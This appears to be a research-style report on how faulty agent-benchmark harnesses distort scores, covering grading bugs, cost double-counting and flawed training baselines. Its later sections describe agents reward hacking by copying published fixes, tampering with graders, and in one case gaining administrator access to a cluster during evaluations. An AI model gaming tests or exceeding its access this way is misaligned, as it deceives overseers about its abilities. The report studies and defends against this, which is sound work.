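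However, faults are becoming easier to find and repair. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher checking their conclusions. That was four fifths as many as engineers found when five worked on each task. Shi and colleagues repaired faulty tasks and dropped only those that stayed broken or became too easy.

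## Why do errors in evaluation software go unnoticed?

Princeton researchers built the agent harness HAL partly to get rid of common bugs. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many benchmarks had no standard harness, and setting one up could take a week. HAL gave nine of them a shared harness. A scaffold's developer only has to supply one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL does the rest, including recording every model call and calculating the cost.

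The project's 21,730 trials produced comparisons that few earlier evaluations had made. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 cases. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, one agent cost $1,577 and scored two points lower than another that cost $171. Scaffolds written for a single benchmark usually beat the team's Generalist scaffold, which works on many benchmarks. They did better in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

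The team also published its code and transcripts. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) uses them to audit HAL. It also audits the published files of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test tau-bench. Without running any agent, Liu found three errors in HAL's results and a problem with regrading in τ²-bench.

### Trials that the grader never saw

In tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and changes bookings in a database. HAL ran nine models on these tasks with both the Generalist, a general-purpose agent, and Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall. It looked as though using a general-purpose agent greatly reduced accuracy.

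The real cause was how the Generalist ended its conversations. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer rarely answers that message with the stop signal, so the conversation usually stays open unless the agent has already transferred the customer. When it stays open, the grader never checks the database, and HAL stores a score of zero, the same as for a failure.

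The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling trials but only 51% of Generalist trials. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the booking system and applied tau-bench's own rule to the ungraded trials. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, Tool-Calling's barely moved, and the two tied. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all trials graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all trials graded |
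|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but most of the gaps are now a few points. Some models have only about 40 Generalist trials, which gives a standard error of almost 8 points, so these small gaps could easily be due to chance.

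Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks that only involve looking something up. On these tasks, tau-bench passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, so some of the new passes required little skill. Tool-Calling had already benefited from the same lenient rule, so applying it to both agents is fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in all 23 of the newly passed trials on these tasks, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures.

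### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL reports costs so that readers can weigh price against accuracy, but in some runs it counted tokens twice. A scaffold often calls a model through a wrapper, software that gives different companies' models the same interface. HAL's logging tool then records both the call to the wrapper and, nested inside it, the call to the company's service. Both records contain the same token count, and HAL added them together. Whether this happened depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true usage and 46 had the right figure.

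HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 with Tool-Calling and high reasoning effort at $149.98, twice the run's actual cost of $74.99. The page lists the same model and scaffold without the extra reasoning at $69.78, so a reader could easily have attributed the difference to reasoning.

If HAL had doubled every cost, comparisons between agents would still have been right. Doubling only some costs can make the cheaper of two agents look more expensive, but it can't fully explain the ninefold cost gap on Online Mind2Web. If HAL had doubled only the larger figure, the gap would still be more than fourfold.

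HAL's transcripts also list some of the grader's actions as the agent's. Tau-bench's grader works out what the database should look like by resetting it and carrying out the reference solution. It uses the same function that carries out the agent's actions, and that function adds every action to one list. HAL saves the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of the records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls. This doesn't change the scores, but anyone who counts actions in these records, or trains a model on them, is partly using the grader's behaviour.

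The grader's actions usually come at the end of a record, but in some Generalist trials they are in the middle, because HAL added the closing message after the grader had run. Liu's own first count missed 73 graded Generalist trials because it treated a trial as graded only if the reference solution came last. Liu posted a correction in November.

### Regrading old transcripts

Liu also regraded published τ²-bench transcripts with several versions of the grading code and got different kinds of result in three sets of tasks.

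The banking tasks' developers had warned that a correction would change scores, and published tables from before and after it. In the files that Liu regraded, no pass became a fail. Even so, the correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

An earlier release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes without a warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

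Regrading went badly wrong for the telecom tasks. Some of the transcripts come from a solo mode, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent operates the customer's tools itself. The regrading software rebuilds the environment and repeats the recorded actions in it. It detects solo mode by looking for one agent name, but four files came from an agent with a slightly different name. For those files it left out the customer's tools, so every action that needed one returned a "not found" message. The software issued warnings but still printed a final score.

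The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, so the name check was almost certainly the cause. Anyone who knew the old scores would notice such a drop, but someone who saw only the new ones might conclude that the agents had performed poorly.

### How sensible code produces a wrong score

Each of these design choices makes sense by itself. Adding up every record avoids missing a call, running the reference solution in the real environment is a faithful way to find the correct final state, and continuing after a mismatch keeps old transcripts usable when tools change. The errors came from how the parts, written by different people at different times, worked together. A reviewer of either codebase alone would have no obvious bug to report, because tau-bench has a clear rule for ending a conversation and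 the Generalist finishes its work and says goodbye.

The results also looked normal. A crash gets attention because it leaves no score, but an ungraded trial gets a zero, the same score as a failed trial. Liu found the errors only by recalculating results from more detailed records and comparing them with the published figures.

Researchers who check benchmarks have found similar faults in their own software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited the questions in safety benchmarks to see whether models' answers changed when they should. One edit changed the style of the answer labels, but the new scoring code never read the field containing the change, so on two benchmarks the model always received the original prompt. An earlier check missed this because it looked at prompts from the old code, where the edit was missing less than 2% of the time.

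While repairing this fault, the team introduced another. The new code requested probabilities only for the most likely tokens and gave any answer outside that list a probability of zero. When none of the possible answers were on the list, the edits seemed to have no effect. The team noticed the error only after inspecting the log-probabilities. The study covered only two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often.

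*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common faults are in cybersecurity benchmarks. It checked each benchmark for every fault on a list, and 34 of the 120 checks found one. The list includes faults in the questions and answer keys, so not all 34 are software errors.

Liu expects many more errors like those in HAL, because other agent benchmarks also wait for a conversation to end before grading, log calls in layers and revise their graders. These similarities are a good reason to look for such errors, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common they are. Liu could audit only leaderboards that publish detailed records, and the others may have more or fewer errors.

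### Why publishing the code wasn't enough

Liu couldn't have done the audit without HAL's published code and transcripts. But if another team had only rerun the code, the Generalist's conversations would again have ended without grading, the costs would again have doubled, and the team might have concluded that the results were reproducible. Liu had to decrypt the transcripts, which HAL encrypts to keep its tasks from being scraped, then work out which trials had reached the grader and grade the rest. Liu reported the errors to HAL in September 2026, almost a year after the HAL paper appeared.

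The HAL team reproduced and confirmed all three errors within five weeks. It added notes to the leaderboard explaining that some reported costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. As of November 3, the team hadn't recalculated the costs or changed the archived transcripts. In mid-November, the leaderboard's home page still listed the Generalist's original airline scores and costs.

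The notes also can't reach people who have already downloaded the transcripts or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests adding a file to the dataset itself that lists each known error, the records it affects and how to correct it.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can find some errors by reading transcripts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that every serious agent evaluation should include this, because a pass or fail result doesn't show how the agent got there. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the method to check whether a run of 40 hacking challenges worked as intended.

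Kirgis and colleagues tested the approach on tau-bench's airline tasks with 13 models. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then had two language models read the transcripts alongside the reference answers and judge whether each attempt should have passed, and they checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictions between the airline's policy and the reference answer, unclear instructions to the simulated customer, and faults in the database or grading.

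Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures amount to about 10 tasks (20.8% of 50 and 40.0% of 25), so the agents had almost never solved the faulty tasks reliably. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the agents, but it doesn't show that they would solve 40% of the faulty tasks after repairs. Starting a review with tasks that agents usually fail also makes it easier to find correct attempts that were marked as failures than incorrect attempts that were marked as passes.

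GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

One objection is that using models to read transcripts brings back the problems of model graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. They recommend comparing the models' judgments with people's on transcripts that weren't used to develop the models' instructions. Cost is another concern, but they argue that researchers learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from spending the same money on extra trials.

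Reading transcripts still doesn't catch everything. The HAL team found by reading them that another tau-bench scaffold had real test questions among its worked examples, but only after paying for the runs. The team withdrew that scaffold's results but didn't notice the Generalist's ungraded trials on the same benchmark. The conversation in such a trial looks normal, and only the grading is missing. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input and decision in the transcript, which would make a missing grade visible. Liu adds that transcripts must show who performed each action, since otherwise a reader may analyse the grader instead of the agent.

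### Failed trials missing from the reports

Most evaluation software doesn't make it easy to see how many trials went wrong. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents. None of them reported the number of failed or skipped trials next to the main score. One repository handled failures in two different ways, so the team classified 51 cases:

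- In 11, failures could change the main score without any sign of it.
- In 31, the software dropped failures, or mixed them in with other results, without a visible count.
- In 9, the software logged failures somewhere but didn't show them next to the score.

OpenAI's simple-evals uses a grading model for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. If the software can't interpret the grading model's reply, it records the question as "not attempted" and leaves it out of the reported accuracy, which covers only attempted questions. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect does better than most because it shows errors for individual tasks by default, but users often switch this setting off and then get no count of each type of error.

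The audit shows how the software treats failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. A missing count does no harm if every trial runs properly, but a reader can't tell whether they all did.

Masters and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified, where two scaffolds used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing fixes counted as failures and 13.3 points when they were left out. The paper's largest effect, 20.9 points, is less relevant here because it comes from changing the standard of success rather than the way failures are handled. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% when a pass required a gold medal instead of an above-median result.

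The team proposes publishing a "rollout card" (a rollout is a trial) with each score. It would contain the records of the trials, the rule used to score them, and a "drops manifest" listing what the score left out. Keeping the records also lets other researchers ask new questions. For example, in the published results of a safety test called GAP, Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of 4,855 agent responses with safe text included forbidden tool calls.

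### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes checks that need only a few lines of code each and no changes to the tasks. They match the errors as follows:

| Check | Error it would expose | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of trials that were graded | The Generalist's ungraded trials | "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" |
| Calculate costs from top-level records, and show how the total over all records compares | Doubled costs | A ratio of exactly 2 |
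| Label each action with its author | The grader's actions in the agent's record | "Agent", "customer" or "grader" beside each action |
| Name the grader version behind each score | Old and new airline scores in one ranking | Two version numbers |
| Stop regrading when too many repeated actions give different results | The collapse of the telecom scores | An error message instead of a score |
| Publish results from before and after regrading | Changes in the banking and airline rankings | The tasks and models that changed |

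τ²-bench has adopted some of this already. It published before-and-after tables for the banking tasks, and its 2.0.0 release keeps old and new results on separate pages with a warning not to compare them. A volunteer has written code that counts mismatches during regrading and can stop when there are too many, but as of early November the developers hadn't accepted it.

Liu designed these checks after finding the errors, so the checks may miss different ones. For example, the share of graded trials would have been 100% for the telecom files, because the software graded every trial, but in the wrong environment. Li and colleagues suggest inspecting the scoring code's raw output for each model and benchmark after every repair, and writing a test for the part that changed. This precaution depends less on knowing the fault in advance.

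## How does a harness tell solving a task from finding the answer?

An agent can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure, either by finding and copying the answer or by interfering with the tests or the recorded result. Researchers call both reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designers intended. A pass is good evidence of skill only if the agent could not access the answer or the grader.

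An agent that interferes with the tests gets a false pass because its solution doesn't work, but a copied bug fix works, so the grader is right to accept it. Even a perfect grader couldn't tell a copied fix from an original one. The mistake is concluding from the pass that the agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed before.

Benchmarks like SWE-bench are especially vulnerable to copying because their tasks are bugs that developers have already fixed. The fixes are on the web, and in some versions of these benchmarks they were also in the version history stored with the code in the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most reward hacks are simple shortcuts like this.

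### Cursor's study

In 2026, Cursor measured how much copying affects scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The company sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer, which compete with Anthropic's products. Jain describes the study for Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* and also promotes the company's private benchmark as an alternative.

Cursor first had an auditing agent read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The model found fixes on the web in 57% of all runs and in the version history in 9%.

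Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, this harness replaces the version history with a single snapshot of the code, and restores the original history only for grading. It also blocks internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The drops are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference for Opus is about 2 points even without pairing the tasks. They also don't depend on the auditor's judgement, which matters because Jain doesn't report how often the auditor agreed with people. Cursor has a commercial reason to question a rival's score, but its own model, Composer, had the largest drop in the study, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider Composer's standard score reliable.

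The effect varied between models. Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages. Some of the results were:

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
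| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard harness and by 6 in the strict one. Someone who used the standard scores to measure progress would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5. Composer falls from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort that Jain lists.

The sizes of these drops partly reflect Cursor's setup. Cursor used copies of the benchmarks' sandboxes from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history. Models also tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

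### What the lower score measures

The 63% and the 14-point drop are consistent because Opus 4.8 could solve many of the tasks without retrieving the fix. On 731 tasks, a score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and 63% of those is about 400. If Opus 4.8 had needed to retrieve the fix for all 400, its score would have dropped to around 32% in the strict harness. It scored 73.0%, so it must have passed at least half of them, and probably about three quarters.

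Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark from its creator, Scale AI, and the company Reflection AI. A leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%). So retrieving a fix doesn't show that a model couldn't have written one. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would understate a model's ability by far more than the standard score overstates it.

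The strict score could still be too low, because the restrictions also remove legitimate help. A programmer fixing a bug might read a library's documentation online, or check old changes to see why someone wrote a line the way they did. Cursor's harness blocks both along with the answers. Jain treats the drop in score only as a proxy for the effect of leaked answers. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, so it can't have gained much from legitimate help, but newer models may be better at using the web for legitimate help as well as for finding answers. Blocking only the pages that contain the fix would separate the two effects better, though someone would have to find all those pages.

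Dan and colleagues' results suggest that strong models can do without the web on this kind of task. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, even though the sandbox could connect only to the service supplying the model's replies. The repairs helped because engineers had rewritten many instructions to include everything the tests require. A few instructions now also mention that there is no network, or give the exact version of a package.

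The strict score could also be too high. The fixes were public before the developers trained these models, so a model may reproduce a fix from its training data even though it can no longer look it up. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions don't prevent this.

Whether a harness should allow web access depends on what the score is for. A company may want its agent to find a published fix when one exists. But most people who read a coding score want to know how the agent would handle a new bug, which has no published fix. Jain reasonably recommends deciding which behaviour to measure, building the harness around it and publishing the setup with the score.

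### Differences between models

Cursor found that copying increased with newer Claude models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for the same trend in 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They confirmed a violation only if the transcript showed a specific shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade. One language model made the first judgement, a second challenged it, and another settled disagreements. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts themselves and agreed on 31. The automated verdict matched theirs on all 31, though the eight they disagreed on were presumably the harder cases.

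On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose and then fell:

| Company | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rate covers only tasks that a model passed, and the newer models also passed fewer of the tasks that had a shortcut. This explains little of the fall at Anthropic, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed too. Differences between the test setups in access to the internet and the version history are a bigger problem, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour by the models. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 5% for the Claude models, so a high rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of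 a high rate on another.

### When searching is the task

Some tests can't block the web because the agent has to search it. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. While searching, an agent may find pages about the benchmark instead of the information it needs. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes degrees of this problem, from a search result that reveals only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier to a page that contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

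Anthropic uses a blocklist of known pages and software that looks for unintended solutions after the run. In March 2026 it improved this software, rechecked its published BrowseComp results and revised them. The revisions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

| Model and setup | Old score | New score | Newly flagged solutions | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
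| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran them, and 8 were still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked all 9 wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran them, and 5 were still correct |

All four changes are smaller than the scores' standard error of about one point. Marking a flagged solution wrong is harsher than rerunning the question. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 22 flagged questions, the agents still answered 13 correctly.

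Cursor and Anthropic measured different things, so the 50-fold gap between their figures does not show how much more finding answers matters on SWE-Bench Pro than on BrowseComp. Cursor removed access to the answers and ran every task again, so its 14 points cover all the passes that depended on that access. Anthropic's revisions cover only the solutions that its earlier software missed and its newer software caught, so they leave out any that neither version could recognise. The revisions are good evidence that the published scores needed little correction for the kinds of leak Anthropic can now detect. The underlying rates may still differ a lot, since every SWE-Bench Pro task has a public fix, while an agent working on BrowseComp has to come across a page that gives the benchmark's answers away.

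### Keeping the grader out of reach

Even with the web blocked, an agent can affect its own grade. Many harnesses test the agent's program by running it in the same sandbox where the agent worked, so anything the agent changed there, on purpose or by accident, can affect the verdict. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites BenchJack, a program that looks for weaknesses in benchmarks. BenchJack got almost full marks on nine of the ten well-known benchmarks it was tried on, without doing the tasks.

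The basic remedy is to grade the agent's work in an environment the agent has never touched. Dan and colleagues save the agent's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy of the sandbox and run the tests there. A few runs by Opus 5, Gemini and Inkling passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the fresh copy because they relied on changes outside the submitted code.

A fresh copy still runs the agent's code next to the tests. Houlamy and colleagues designed a harness called SplitBench to separate these too. One of their example tasks is to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench grades it as follows:

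1. When the agent finishes, the harness saves its work and copies it into a fresh environment. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets its own.
2. A separate program called the Oracle, which holds the expected answers, sends in the input "abcdef" and the instruction to take every second letter.
3. The agent's code runs on this input, and the environment returns the output.
4. The Oracle compares the output with "ace" and decides whether the test has passed.

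The expected answer never enters the environment where the agent's code runs. Even if that code took over the whole environment, it could only return an output, which would still have to be right.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of agents' attempts, so the extra protection hardly changes ordinary results. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 deliberate attacks and SplitBench accepted none, but this comparison favours SplitBench because each conversion was required to reject these attacks. In a harder test, agents that could read the grading code but not the expected answers tried to pass without solving the tasks. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the other 25% exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.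 Most exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, which separating the grader can't fix.

Separation also can't stop a model from remembering an answer. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that, for some of its tasks, changes the values in public tests so that the correct outputs differ from any the agent could have seen. Its grader also rebuilds each program from source code and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score.

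### Checking after the run

Labs that run public benchmarks have had to make some of these repairs themselves. The Chinese company Xiaomi, which developed the model MiMo-V2-Flash, found later fixes in the version history of SWE-bench's official sandboxes and switched to corrected ones. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that the leak can affect training as well as scores, because a model trained on such tasks earns rewards for looking up the fix. The AI company Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents retrieve answers in some form. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed the leaked history, then checked every run with a model that looks for retrieved answers, followed by a manual review, and found no significant reward hacking.

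New runs need checking because a repair can fail unnoticed. Luo and colleagues repaired one SWE-Bench Pro task and confirmed that the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But the protected material was still available elsewhere in the sandbox, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed the extra copy, no later attempt reached the material.

A repair can also make a task impossible to solve. In another of Luo and colleagues' cases, agents had to reconstruct a description of a robot, and three models had passed by finding the original online. After the team blocked internet access, each model got three new attempts, and only one attempt in total passed. That pass showed that the task is solvable. Without it, the team would have reported the task as sealed but not yet ready for use.

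These audits examine what the agent did on its task and assume that the harness is unchanged. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. A lab must therefore also verify the harness after a run. It could detect many of the changes that an agent could make with such access by comparing the settings with a protected copy and regrading the saved work with a clean version of the grader. Leaked grading code does less damage in a design like SplitBench, where only the expected answers and a random seed for each run have to stay secret.

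## Which research conclusions have faulty harnesses distorted?

In late November 2025, Princeton's HAL leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests the ability to reproduce published research. About a week later its score was 95%, and the HAL team declared the benchmark solved. Someone who read only the first score could have concluded that the best models still failed at most of the tasks.

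### Claims about what a model can do

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the results. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and found errors in the grading. The HAL team checked his results and described them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% (19 of 45 tasks) to 78% (35 of 45). Correcting the grading raised it to 95% (42 of 44).

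The HAL team and Anthropic describe these faults in the tasks and grading:

- The range of accepted answers could shrink to a single number. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall. With three runs, this is the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so the grader marked "96.12" wrong when it expected 96.124991….
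- Some instructions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the reasonable interpretations.
- Some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could be sure of reproducing the expected result exactly.
- One paper's code downloaded its data from a web address that no longer worked.

The team removed the task with the missing data, checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight other affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. (The old grader must already have passed one of these nine tasks, since 35 + 8 is 43.)

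On these figures, the scaffold accounts for 36 points of the rise and the grading for about 17. That split depends on the order of the changes, because the team reports corrected grades only for the Claude Code run, and the old grader may have wrongly rejected some of CORE-Agent's answers too. The 95% also isn't comparable with the other scores on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, which all come from the automatic grader.

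The scaffold also changed the order of the models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 seemed worse than the older Opus 4.1, scoring 9 points lower. That gap is only four tasks in single runs, so it could be chance. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 led by 36 points, which is too large to be chance. The HAL team doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

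The grading faults mattered less when agents were weaker. The old grader rejected 7 or 8 of Opus 4.5's 42 correct answers. At the same rate, an agent that solved 20% of the tasks, roughly the best score when the benchmark was built, would have lost only about 4 points. Stronger agents also found correct methods the benchmark's makers hadn't expected, which gave the grader more chances to be wrong.

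Faults have also affected METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to Anthropic, METR found several tasks in which the agent was instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if it exceeded that score. A model that stops at the target, as instructed, therefore fails, while one that ignores the target and scores higher passes. Anthropic writes that this penalised Claude, but doesn't give the number of tasks or the size of the effect.

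METR has since removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It usually removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to reward hack or their scoring contained an error. The new estimates ranged from 57% lower to 55% higher than the old ones. METR attributes most of this difference to the new mix of tasks and to chance, so these figures don't measure the effect of the faults alone.

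A mistake in the last step, turning pass rates into a time horizon, had a clearer effect. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting code unintentionally penalized steep curves. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest ones, and a gentler slope moves that point to even longer tasks. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

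Even the corrected method can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. Without those few failures, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

### Claims that a training method works

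Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. Researchers usually report the gain as the score after training minus the score before, so a harness that scores the starting model too low exaggerates the gain.

Suppose a model can solve 64% of a set of mathematics problems both before and after training. Before training, it writes a quarter of its correct answers in a form the grader can't read, so it scores 48%. Training rewards only answers the grader can read, so the model learns to use the right form. If the grader now misses 2% of the correct answers, the model scores 63%. Its score has risen 15 points, although it is no better at mathematics.

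*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting scores, measured before training, in seven widely shared papers with those published by the makers of the Qwen models or measured in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the seven papers had reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the score after training was below the properly measured starting score. Likely causes of the low starting scores include strict answer formats, unsuitable temperatures, short limits on replies and a lack of worked examples.

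One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the rewards were random. Another reported a gain of 37.6 points from training on a single example, according to a summary of the critique, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* The re-measured starting scores make both gains look smaller:

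| Training | Reported score before | Reported score after | Re-measured score before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 49% | about 70% | 64.3% |
| One example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 73.6% | 51.7% |

Subtracting the re-measured starting scores leaves gains of about 6 and 22 points. These figures are unreliable because they compare scores from two different harnesses, and the better harness might have raised the trained models' scores too. The table therefore shows only that the papers' evidence for the size of the gains is weak. Testing each model before and after training in the same harness would give a reliable measurement. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual answers so that others can run such checks.

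Hochlehnert and colleagues did run models from before and after training in one harness. They used the same software and type of machine throughout, chose the best temperature for each model, and averaged ten runs on small tests and three on larger ones. Some of their results were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, before training | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
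| The same model after Open-RS1 training | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| The same model after DeepScaleR training | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| The same model after Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, including AIME, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Scores on AIME's 30 problems varied so much between runs that one lucky run could have looked like a real gain. The researchers did confirm DeepScaleR's improvement.

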